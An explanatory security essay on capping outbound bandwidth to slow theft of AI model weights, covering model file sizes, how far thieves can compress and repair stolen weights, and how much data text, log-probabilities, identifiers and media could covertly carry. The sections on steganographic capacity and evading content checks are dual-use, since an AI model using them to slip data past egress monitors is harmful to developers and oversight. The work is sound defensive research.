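# Limiting outbound bandwidth to prevent bulk theft of AI model weights

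## Why the size of the weights helps the defender

A large language model is stored mostly as *weights*, a very large collection of numbers set during training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware without the developer's control or safeguards, so developers of advanced models put a good deal of effort into preventing theft.

Because model weights are large, a developer can slow their theft with an *outbound cap*, an enforced upper limit on the rate at which data leaves the machines holding them. Even for a thief who has taken over those machines, the minimum time needed to get the weights out is their size divided by the cap.

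Model weights are large files. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, noted that current models can have trillions of parameters (individual weights), which take up terabytes. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, an article from the time of Claude 2, already described the weights of Anthropic's model as a "terabyte-sized file".

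To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a hypothetical service has a model with 1 TB of weights (10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits) and produces 250 billion *tokens* of output a day. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. At 4 bytes a token, the service sends out about 1 TB of plain text a day.

### What one request sends out

Customers usually reach a large model through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed format for programs to send each other requests and responses. Suppose a lawyer pastes a 20,000-token contract into an application and asks for a summary.

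The application sends this text, the *prompt*, to an API server, which faces the internet and holds no weights. The API server passes the prompt to an *inference server*, which holds the weights and uses them to compute responses. It also passes along settings, including the *sampling seed*, a number that fixes the random choices made during generation. The inference server processes the whole prompt in one pass and then generates the summary token by token. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary and uses the seed to pick one. It then sends the finished summary, say 500 tokens, to the API server, which returns it to the lawyer.

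The boundary to watch runs around the inference servers. In this request, 20,000 tokens crossed it going in and 500 coming out. The prompt doesn't have to come back out, because the API server still has its own copy. Security engineers use the word *egress* for data that leaves a defined boundary, such as a server, a rack or a data centre. Language models tend to send out less data than they take in. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives an informal estimate, drawn from about twenty people working on AI safety, that roughly twenty times as much data went into the models as came out. Some traffic besides responses also has to leave, such as administrators' remote sessions, but it can be tiny by comparison.

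None of the weights need to cross the boundary during this process. The lawyer's summary is about 2,000 bytes of text, and the weights are 500 million times larger. But the imaginary service sends out 500 million summaries of that length every day, which together are as large as the weights.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The case for a cap starts from the pessimistic assumption that the break-in has already succeeded, and the arithmetic does not depend on how the attacker got in. The attacker controls the inference servers, can read the weights and run any code there, and chooses every bit of every response. An outside partner uses the service like any customer, sending prompts and reading replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way and lets the partner choose the prompts, sampling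 settings, seeds and query rate.

Against this stand some things the attacker cannot do:

- The attacker cannot carry hardware out of the building.
- The attacker cannot use *side channels*, which are unintended signals such as the timing of messages or the power a machine draws.
- The attacker does not control the equipment that enforces the cap, and no second route leads around it. A developer's laptop with a copy of the weights on it would be such a route.

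Karvonen argues that if a facility has perfect physical security, the weights have to leave through its internet connection. No real facility is perfect, and a thief might still drill through a wall or have a member of staff smuggle out a storage device. But such attacks require people on site, which removes the main attraction of hacking, that the thief can do it from another country. The assumption of perfect physical security doesn't describe the average data centre, so a developer has to make it true, or nearly true, before relying on the calculation below.

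### Ten days for a terabyte

Now put a cap of 100 GB a day on the only link out of the inference servers. If the thief needs all of the weights, the least time the theft can take is

1 TB ÷ 100 GB per day = 10 days.

The calculation doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is or on anyone noticing the theft while it happens. The attacker can encrypt the file, spread it over a thousand customer accounts or disguise it as ordinary prose, but the data still has to pass through the same link at the same rate. Disguising the file slows the theft, since the hidden data takes up only part of the message that hides it. *Text compression can help secure model weights* describes a single wire out of a GPU, the type of chip that runs these models, with the same limit of 100 GB a day. An attacker with full control of the chip still couldn't send out more than that.

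A cap does nothing of the sort for most other secrets. Spread evenly, 100 GB a day is about 1.16 MB a second, and at that rate the minimum times look like this (the sizes are again only examples):

| Secret | Size | Minimum time to copy out |
|---|---|---|
| Password | 16 bytes | 14 millionths of a second |
| Source code file | 100 KB | under a tenth of a second |
| One person's email archive | 1 GB | 14 minutes |
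| Model weights | 1 TB | 10 days |

Any link fast enough to be useful can carry a password out immediately. To keep passwords or source code in, a defender has to inspect the contents of the traffic, which a clever thief can disguise. Model weights are so large that the defender can count outgoing bytes instead, which is much simpler and harder to get wrong.

The value of the ten-day delay depends on the developer's other defenses, because a bandwidth cap doesn't detect theft by itself. The cap prevents the worst case, in which a thief takes all the weights in one quick operation and doesn't care about an alarm that goes off afterwards. When the theft takes days, an alarm in the first hours can still give the developer time to keep most of the file from being stolen.

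This calculation can mislead in two ways. First, the thief does not need the file itself, only enough bytes to rebuild a model worth having. If 250 GB were enough, the theft would take at least two and a half days instead of ten. Second, a cap of 100 GB a day may be too low for legitimate traffic. If the hypothetical service sent its responses as plain text, they would come to 1 TB a day, and the cap would block nine tenths of them. A cap high enough to let all of that text through would guarantee a delay of only one day.

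### Why not let nothing out at all

Computer security has a stricter ideal than delay, called *noninterference*. A system has this property if an outsider would see the same behaviour whatever the secret was.

A useful model API cannot make its responses independent of its weights. As Rinberg and colleagues explain, the weights, the prompt and the seed together determine the response, apart from small numerical variations between runs. If the server ran different weights, a lawyer asking for a summary would get a different one. Responses that did not depend on the weights would reveal nothing about them, but nobody would pay for such a service. Even an honest service therefore reveals something about its weights with every answer, so the defender has to ask how much information can leave. The formal answer is a *leakage bound*, an upper limit in bits on what observations can reveal.

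### Where the proposal comes from

The best-known statement of the idea is Greenblatt (2024), *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*, posted on 6 February 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, also published a version on its blog as *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. RAND, a US research organisation, had already published a report on defending model weights. Greenblatt's contribution was to work out the consequences of weights being enormous, unlike dissidents' emails or source code.

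Greenblatt expected that this sort of proposal was already well known, and was unsure who had come up with which part of it. He also wrote that he was not a security expert, that he had spent about four hours on the post in addition to perhaps 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion, and that no expert had reviewed it.

With those caveats, he gave about a 25% chance that the proposal could, relatively cheaply, ensure that attackers cannot extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that non-trivial effort on compressing responses and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. Both numbers are one researcher's judgement from early 2024 and are not based on measurements.

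He was most uncertain about the ratio between the text a model produces over its lifetime and the size of its weights. He argued that the two might be surprisingly close, at least for a developer's best model. If a developer expected to generate vastly more tokens than it had trained the model on, it would do better to spend more on training a better model. That should keep lifetime output within a factor of ten or a hundred of the training data, and possibly below it. The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule for dividing up a training budget, calls for about twenty training tokens per parameter, so the number of output tokens could be in the same range as the number of parameters.

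He imagined a future model with 10^14 bytes of weights that writes a short book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. At 100,000 tokens a book, that is 8 × 10^14 tokens. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, which he called optimistic, the books would take up 10^13 bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. A developer could then set a lifetime limit on the model's outbound data that is smaller than the weights, so a thief could not get all of them out, however long the thief waited.

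He expected the argument to work less well for smaller models built to run cheaply and used very heavily. Later traffic estimates also cast doubt on the strong version. *Text compression can help secure model weights* gives rough guesses of about 1 TB for the text OpenAI produces each day and about 1 TB for the size of a frontier model. A reader who replied with public token counts from OpenAI and Google estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, against weights of 1 to 10 TB. If these guesses are roughly right, a day's uncompressed text is about as large as the weights, and a year's text is several hundred times larger. The estimates do not separate traffic by model, so they probably overstate the output of the most valuable one. Still, they favour the more modest version of the proposal, in which the cap delays theft by a calculable amount of time. Anthropic had put a form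 of the proposal into practice by May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among the company's security measures.

Cryptographers reached the same idea separately and much earlier. Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish (2006) defined the Bounded Retrieval Model, in which an intruder can access stored data but can retrieve only a limited amount of it. They gave practical reasons for the limit, one being that even a simple intrusion detection system can notice large and repeated access to stored data. If so, it makes sense to make a small secret large on purpose. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, designed encryption with an enormously long key, so that malware on the user's machine cannot get enough of it out. The long key takes up storage but hardly slows encryption, and their central result limits how well a thief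 who has part of the key can guess a short sample of its bits. Champion, Waters and Wu (2025), in *Adaptively-Secure Big-Key Identity-Based Encryption*, start from the inconvenience that users must keep the huge key on every device they own. An AI developer doesn't have to weigh this inconvenience, since the weights are huge anyway. But a key's length shows how much data a thief has to move only because cryptographers can pick the key at random, and a random key does not compress. Developers don't pick weights at random, so the defender has to find out how far they can be compressed.

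## Working out how many bytes a thief needs

The size that matters for the calculation is the *effective size*, the fewest bytes a thief must receive to rebuild a model worth having. The formula is short:

effective size in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 ÷ compression factor

Everything before the last division gives the size of the file as the developer stores it. The compression factor is how many times smaller a thief can make that file and still have a useful model. The developer can measure the file size directly, so nearly all of the uncertainty is in the compression factor.

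Suppose the hypothetical service's model has 500 billion parameters and the developer stores each one in 16 bits. The weights then total 8 × 10^12 bits, or the 1 TB assumed so far.

### Counting parameters and bits

Many of the largest models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many separate blocks of weights called experts. A small routing component picks a few experts for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts and sends each token to 16 of them.

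Developers of such models publish two parameter counts. The active count covers the weights used for any one token and determines how much computation that token takes. The total count determines how much a thief must copy, because the next token may go to different experts. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, so anyone who used the active count would underestimate the file size by a factor of 27. A large gap is usual for this type of model. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) reports that recent open models of this type have roughly 750 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and activate only 32 to 104 billion per token.

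The second quantity is the number of bits per parameter. To save memory, developers often store weights in fewer than 16 bits, which is called *quantisation*. A model in a 4-bit format still averages more than 4 bits per parameter, because the file also holds scaling factors for groups of weights and keeps some parts at higher precision. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a released *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights, that has 124.453 billion parameters and takes up 74.987 GB. That comes to 4.82 bits per parameter.

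The same division works for any model whose weights are public. In the table below, the parameter counts of the two DeepSeek models come from DeepSeek's model card, but their sizes are second-hand, from 4o4-ai's *deepseek v4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price*. The size of Kimi K3 comes from a copy of its files on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the same figure for the original release. Lee and colleagues report the size of Kimi K2.5, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, reports the size of Kimi K2.

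| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | File size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 959 GB | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 595 GB | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 160 GB | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 865 GB | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 4.5 |

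The figures in the last column are approximate because the parameter counts are rounded. Depending on the tool, "gigabyte" can mean either 10^9 bytes or 2^30 bytes, which is about 7% more.

Kimi K2 and K2.5 have the same number of parameters, but the K2.5 file is 38% smaller because Moonshot released it in a 4-bit format. Using 4 bits seems to reduce performance very little. When the software company Red Hat cut Kimi K2 to 4 bits, the model's score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 94.92 to 94.84, according to Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*. One easy test doesn't prove much, but Lee and colleagues ran six tests on a 4-bit version of Kimi K2.5 and found that it kept 99.4% of the reference model's average score.

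A thief who finds a 16-bit file can therefore make it about four times smaller with almost no loss in quality. If the developer already serves the model at 4 bits, the file is already that small, and compressing it further does more damage.

Outsiders can only estimate the size of closed models. The most detailed estimate is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it has 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. The paper gives no range for the parameter count, but storing the same parameters at 4 bits each would reduce the size to 0.9 TB. That is close to the compressed size of about 1 TB that Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, assumed for the same model. Newer closed models could be larger or smaller, and outsiders can say little more than the earlier guess of 1 to 10 TB.

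### Why a thief can compress more than a service can

A company that serves a model needs its compressed weights to run fast and give good answers on every request. A thief can accept much more damage from compression, because the thief can decompress the stolen file on other hardware and then train the model for a while to repair it. The thief needs to do this only once, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch.

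Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief could compress a model on this basis. They compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then decompressed them and trained them further. They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%, and with the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For comparison, they compressed the same models with AQLM, a leading method for running models efficiently.

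| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU after repair | Loss after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 | 3.28 | |
| | 2.03 | 7.9x | 55.5 | 3.33 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9x | 54.9 | 3.69 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6x | 48.4 | 4.27 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 | 2.55 | |
| | 3.01 | 5.3x | 65.5 | 2.81 | 65.6 |
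| | 2.26 | 7.1x | 61.2 | 3.16 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5x | 48.5 | 3.22 | 34.0 |

The main result is at 1.15 bits, where the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, while AQLM at the same size reduced it to guessing. The repair took about 1 billion tokens of training, roughly 1/7,000 of the 7 trillion used to train Qwen2 originally. At the same ratio, repairing a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $14,000. A large model might need proportionally more, but even a hundred times that sum would be cheap for the thief.

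The compressed weights must have carried the model's knowledge, because the repair training alone could not supply it. Brown and colleagues tested this by giving the same training to a network with random weights, which scored 25.6 on MMLU, no better than guessing.

The paper describes this result as 16x compression without a reduction in performance, which somewhat overstates it. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a factor of 13.9, and the loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69. That rise of 0.41 means the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability on average. It is also more than half the difference in loss between the two intact models, so by this measure the thief's copy has moved more than halfway towards a noticeably weaker model. The MMLU score doesn't reflect this decline. Which measure matters more depends on what the thief wants the model for.

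The results for Qwen2-7B are weaker. At 1.52 bits, its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, and at the two milder settings the thief's approach did about as well as AQLM. This model got only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth as many as the smaller one, which may explain the difference. Still, the evidence for near-complete recovery at around 1 bit comes from a single model of 1.5 billion parameters, several hundred times smaller than the models developers most want to protect.

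### Could it be a hundredfold?

Brown and colleagues estimate that attackers could compress weights by 16x to 100x, and they suggest that Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, might go down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a factor of 160. If they are right about the last figure, the hypothetical service's terabyte would shrink to about 6 GB, and an outbound cap on its servers would be of little use.

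The figure for Llama-3-70B is based only on *reconstruction error*, the average squared difference between the original weights and those recovered after compression. Brown and colleagues found that this error stayed very low as they compressed the weights down to 0.1 bits. They did not repair the model or test what it could do because they lacked the computing resources.

A low reconstruction error may not mean much here. Under the paper's definition, the error depends on how large the weights are to begin with. Wider networks tend to have smaller individual weights, so the same relative damage produces a smaller number. Information theory also limits how low the error can go. If the weights were independent draws from a bell curve, no method could bring the squared error below 2^(−2R) times their variance, where R is the number of bits per weight. This minimum is 0.4% of the variance at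 4 bits, 25% at 1 bit and 87% at 0.1 bits, which is hardly better than replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have some structure, so a compressor can beat these values, but reaching a low error at 0.1 bits would require an enormous amount of structure.

However, the minimum error at 1.15 bits is about 20% of the variance, and the small Qwen2 model recovered well from roughly that much damage. The error can therefore make the damage look either better or worse than it is, and only testing the repaired model can show how well it performs. The most extreme such test in the Qwen2 experiments, at 0.58 bits, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 8 points. To calculate how long a theft would take, Brown and colleagues use a factor of 32, which they describe as extreme.

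Brown and colleagues also argue that larger models are easier to compress, in which case their results on small models would understate how far large ones can be compressed. Their evidence is again reconstruction error, but Lee and colleagues have since measured actual performance on much larger models. They compressed the experts of three models to what works out at 2.5 to 3 bits per weight. The smallest, with 30 billion parameters, kept 89.3% of its average score on six tests. A model with 397 billion parameters kept 93.7%, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 kept 96.1%. The trend is in the predicted direction, though there are only three models and they differ in more than size. The compression was meant for running a service, and a thief could add repair training and would probably do better.

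Other papers report stronger compression. *PocketLLM* (2025) claims that simple further training restores a model's accuracy even at 20x compression. The paper equates 8x with 4 bits per weight, so its baseline is 32 bits, and 20x means 1.6 bits per weight, or 10x from a 16-bit baseline. *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes down to 0.5 bits per weight with a performance loss it calls tolerable. Defenders should convert such claims to bits per weight, then check how large the tested model was and what it could still do after compression.

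On this evidence, about 1 bit per parameter is a reasonable planning value for a determined thief. A hundredfold reduction may be possible, but none of these experiments has shown it with a working model. Because a defender loses more by assuming too little compression than too much, it makes sense to check whether a security claim also holds at 0.5 bits. The value needs regular review because researchers keep looking for ways to run models in less memory, and each success reduces the number of bytes a thief needs.

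The thief could also train a smaller imitation of the model on the developer's own machines and send that out instead. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed, since it would occupy many GPUs for a while.

### Partial copies and head starts

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is plausible for a thief who copies the file from front to back and gets caught halfway, because every token has to pass through all the layers, and a network missing half of them doesn't work. They don't test this assumption, though. In their other results, a copy of Qwen2-1.5B at 0.58 bits per parameter was less than 4% of the original's size, but after repair it kept about three quarters of the original's lead over guessing on MMLU. So a developer who sees that 4% of the file's bytes have left can't conclude that the thief has only 4% of the model.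 Alarm thresholds should be fractions of a cautious estimate of the model's effective size.

The formula also assumes that the thief starts with nothing. Some thieves will already have an earlier version of the model, or the company may have built the model from a public one. In either case, the thief needs only the difference between the two models.

The size of the difference depends on the training in between. Companies sometimes adapt a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. If the hypothetical 1 TB model were a public model with an add-on of 1% of its size, a thief would need only the 10 GB add-on, even without compression. If the company has trained all of the weights further, the difference contains as many numbers as the model. But many of the weights may have changed only slightly, and small changes take fewer bits to describe. A developer can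 measure this by compressing the difference between two of its own checkpoints. It should do this before assuming that a thief would need a full terabyte for each new release, particularly if it suspects that someone has stolen an earlier one.

Weights become less valuable to a thief as free models catch up. In Moonshot's own comparison, on the Kimi K3 page at Hugging Face, K3 scored 67.5 on the programming test DeepSWE, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.0 and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0. If these numbers are fair, a thief who mainly wanted GPT-5.5's skill on such programming tasks could download something as good by late July 2026. A developer's test of its own product is weak evidence, and two models with the same score on one test may differ a lot elsewhere. Even so, the comparison suggests that protection has to last roughly as long as the model stays ahead of the best one a thief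 could get legally.

Some uses of stolen weights don't depend on that lead. A thief can search the weights for weaknesses and use them to attack the developer's live service for as long as it runs that model.

### Making the weights harder to shrink

To raise the effective size, a developer would have to make the weights contain more information that the model needs. Padding the file or storing the weights at higher precision wouldn't work, because a thief can discard the extra bits.

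Brown and colleagues tried to achieve this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a later model of the same size, on another 100 million tokens. They penalized similarity between the rows of each weight matrix, because similar rows are easier to compress. The weights became 3 to 10% harder to compress, though the improvement was noisy and was most consistent at low numbers of bits. If it carried over to the hypothetical service, it would raise an effective size of 62.5 GB by 2 to 6 GB. They again measured reconstruction error, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would remain after a thief repaired the model.

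Another idea is to keep rearranging the weights. The order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary, so a developer can shuffle them, adjust the connections to match and get exactly the same answers as before. Redwood Research's version of Greenblatt's post suggests that servers do this regularly. Pieces of the model copied before and after a shuffle would not fit together. The thief would have to either undo each shuffle, which might be hard without attracting attention, or use substantially more bandwidth.

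Brown and colleagues examined a scheme of this kind that applies a new transformation to part of the weights at set intervals and wipes the GPU's memory each time, so that no old copy remains. A thief can undo the transformations. The researchers show mathematically that differently transformed copies can be brought most of the way back to a common form, and in an experiment on a single layer, a few dozen training steps made the layer useful again. Doing this for the whole model at once was much harder, but they expect a thief to be able to go layer by layer.

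They also tried adding noise to the weights to make the common form harder to recover. This increased the thief's reconstruction error by nearly 50%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, which is a large loss for a defence, and they thought a sophisticated attacker could filter the noise out. They concluded that rearrangement is insufficient by itself. It may still be worth having, since it forces the thief to do extra computation on machines that the developer is watching, but a developer shouldn't count it as an increase in effective size.

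Brown and colleagues favour a defence that does not change the size of the weights. It hides a mark in them that records where and when a copy was made, so that the developer can later identify a stolen copy. They found that the mark took few resources to add and could still be read after 1.2 million tokens of further training. That is far less than the billion tokens used in their repair, and they did not test the mark against deliberate removal.

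### Three sizes for the hypothetical service

Later calculations for the 1 TB model should use a small set of values for the number of bytes a thief needs. The assumptions about the thief behind each value depend on how the developer stores the weights. The table compares the model assumed above, which has 500 billion parameters at 16 bits, with one that has 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits. The second model also fills 1 TB and is closer to the open models of 2026.

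| Effective size | Compression of the served file | Bits per parameter if served at 16 bits | Bits per parameter if served at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | none | 16 | 4 |
| 250 GB | 4x | 4 | 1 |
| 62.5 GB | 16x | 1 | 0.25 |

Any competent thief could compress a 16-bit file to 250 GB, but reaching 62.5 GB would take slightly more compression than the best result for Qwen2-1.5B. With a 4-bit file, reaching 250 GB would take the kind of compression that Brown and colleagues showed on that small model, and reaching 62.5 GB would take more than they tested on any repaired Qwen2 model. A developer who doesn't want to rely on the difference between the two formats can use 1 TB as served, 250 GB at 4x compression and 62.5 GB at 16x in either case.

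## Measuring how much information responses can carry

Besides the effective size, a defender needs to know how much data the service's responses could carry each day. This depends on each response's *output capacity*, the most information, in bits, that it could hold if an attacker chose its content.

There are three common ways to measure output capacity, and for the hypothetical service the highest result is about thirty times the lowest. Each is valid but assumes a different kind of check on what leaves the inference servers.

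### Bytes, tokens and entropy

The simplest measure is the number of bytes sent over the link. Each token takes 4 bytes, or 32 bits, which gives the 1 TB a day assumed from the start. If the link passes on whatever bytes the inference servers send, the thief can use all of them to carry weights.

The figure is lower if a device outside the attacker's control accepts only tokens from the model's vocabulary and counts them. Each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most log2(200,000), or about 17.6 bits, so the responses can carry at most 550 GB a day. This is less than the byte count because at most 200,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible four-byte strings are tokens. Random characters would break up into many short tokens, and the device would count every one. The lower figure holds only if the cap is a number of tokens, because under a cap in bytes the attacker could send more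 tokens by choosing short ones.

Randomly chosen tokens read as gibberish, which even a simple filter would detect. To make the responses pass for the model's ordinary output, a thief has to pick each token about as often as the model would. The thief can then send no more information than the *entropy* of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Rinberg and colleagues prove a version of this limit for *steganography*, the practice of hiding data inside messages that look ordinary. If the hidden data contains more information than the entropy of the messages, the recipient cannot always recover it. They note that existing methods for language models come close to the limit, so a defender should assume that a thief can reach it.

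The table assumes an average entropy of 1 bit per token, a round number that the measurements below make plausible.

| Measure | Bits per token | One 500-token summary | All output in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes on the wire | 32 | 2,000 bytes | 1 TB |
| Choice of token | 17.6 | 1,100 bytes | 550 GB |
| Entropy | 1 | 63 bytes | 31 GB |

The low entropy figure applies only if the developer checks the content of responses and the thief needs to pass the check. Counting bytes or tokens does not enforce it. A thief who doesn't care about setting off an alarm can use the full 17.6 or 32 bits until someone cuts the connection. A replay check, which re-runs logged requests with their original sampling seeds, can bring the figure well below the entropy, because fixing the seed removes most of the variation in the model's output.

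### Calculating entropy by hand

Suppose the lawyer's summary has got as far as "The tenant must", and the model considers four tokens that could come next. A token with probability p conveys log2(1/p) bits when it appears, so unlikely tokens convey more. Entropy is the average over all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

H = sum of p × log2(1/p)

| Next token | Probability | Bits conveyed | Probability × bits |
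|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| give | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| notify | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| return | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to 1.75 bits. If the four tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the most that a choice among four can convey. If the model gave "pay" a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be only 0.24 bits.

Customers can often change the entropy through a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, the server raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the entropy from 1.75 to 1.19 bits, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 1.94. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token and the entropy falls to zero. A second setting, *top-p*, discards the least likely tokens before the choice. At 0.9, the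 server keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

### What researchers have measured

The most useful measurements are in *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), which reports a *branching factor*, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average entropy. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits per token, so a branching factor of 2 means 1 bit per token. The table converts some of the paper's results to bits per token, all with top-p at 0.9. The conversion is approximate because the published factors are averages over many prompts.

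| Model | Task | Temperature | Branching factor | Entropy, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, before chat training | Science questions | 0.6 | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model | Science questions | 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model | Science questions | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| An open model before chat training | Stories | 1.0 | 4.05 | 2.02 |
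| The same model after training on example answers | Stories | 1.0 | 2.35 | 1.23 |
| The same model after further training on preferences | Stories | 1.0 | 2.17 | 1.12 |

Stories have several times the entropy of science answers here, though part of the difference comes from the higher temperature. Training a model to be a helpful assistant also makes it more predictable. Yang and colleagues found that this training typically cuts the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its original value. The effect is greatest at the start of a response, where the factor fell in one case from 12 to 1.2 (from about 3.6 bits to 0.3).

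Longer responses usually have lower entropy per token, because the model becomes more predictable as it builds on its own text. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more. A model's next step in a task was also less predictable after a message that part of its plan no longer worked than when everything went as expected. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by using software and reading the results, gets such messages all the time, so a developer shouldn't assume that its long outputs become more predictable as an essay does.

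The low average entropy of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, comes from a very uneven distribution. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics at temperature 1. Most of the capacity is at the few points where the reasoning could go in several directions, and a defender who samples only a few hundred tokens could easily miss them.

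At the rates in the table, the hypothetical service's daily output would have an entropy of about 9 GB if it were all science reasoning and 35 GB if it were all stories by a chat model. One bit per token, or 31 GB, therefore looks like a cautious value for ordinary mixed traffic. But the models are much weaker than the frontier models of 2026, and setting top-p at 0.9 excludes the unlikely tokens that carry the most information. If a service lets customers turn off top-p filtering, its output will have higher entropy.

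A developer needs few resources to measure its own model. For short responses, Yang and colleagues calculate the entropy over all the tokens that top-p leaves at each position, as in the hand calculation. For long responses, they average log2(1/p) over only the tokens the model chose, which gives nearly the same result and needs far less memory. They warn that this average can underestimate the entropy when there are few samples, because rare tokens may not appear. The measurement should use the live service's temperature and filters and cover each type of request separately.

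### Everything else in a response

Responses usually contain more than text. A program can request *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose or nearly chose. It can also request an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text for use in search. A response can include a *tool call*, a structured request for other software to do something, such as look up a date in a calendar. Some services return images, audio or video, and every response has identifiers and headers that help computers route it.

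The next table estimates the raw capacity of one typical item of each kind. The image size, 1536 by 1024 pixels, comes from McGuinness's *OpenAI Dev Day*, which lists it for images from OpenAI's API. The other sizes are illustrative assumptions, which a developer should replace with the limits of its own API.

| Item | Size | Bits | Relative to the summary's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one summary | 500 tokens of 4 bytes | 16,000 | 1 |
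| Identifier | 128 bits | 128 | 0.008 |
| Tool call | 100 tokens of 4 bytes | 3,200 | 0.2 |
| Headers | 500 bytes | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| Embedding | 3,072 numbers of 32 bits | 98,000 | 6 |
| Log-probabilities for one summary | 20 candidates for each token, 49.6 bits each | 496,000 | 31 |
| One minute of audio | 24,000 samples a second, 16 bits each | 23 million | 1,440 |
| One image | 1.57 million pixels, 24 bits each | 38 million | 2,360 |
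| Ten seconds of video | 5 million bits a second | 50 million | 3,125 |

(The 49.6 bits for each candidate are 17.6 for the token and 32 for its log-probability.)

Media files account for most of the capacity wherever they are present. If one summary in 2,360 came with an image, the images would have as much capacity as all of the service's text. Real image and audio files are compressed and might be a tenth of the size in the table, but even then an image would hold over 200 times as much as the summary. The need to look ordinary also reduces the capacity of pictures and sound much less than that of text, because people don't notice small changes in colour or volume. However, companies often generate media with separate models, and if those run on other servers, their files don't cross the boundary around the weights that the cap protects.

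Log-probabilities are the largest item that comes directly from a text model. If 1% of the hypothetical service's 500 million daily summaries included them, they would add 310 GB a day. Their last few digits vary from run to run for harmless numerical reasons, so a check can't require exact values.

No statistical test can tell a genuine 128-bit identifier from stolen data, because identifiers are supposed to be random. Over 500 million responses a day, identifiers alone could carry 8 GB, about as much as the entropy of the text if all of it were science reasoning. The developer can remove this capacity by having the API server create the identifiers outside the boundary. The server can create most headers there too.

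Tool calls consist of tokens, so they belong in the token count. None of these figures include information in the timing of messages.

### How much real services send

A developer can measure its traffic from its own logs, but outsiders have to rely on the totals companies announce. These nearly always combine input with output and cover many models.

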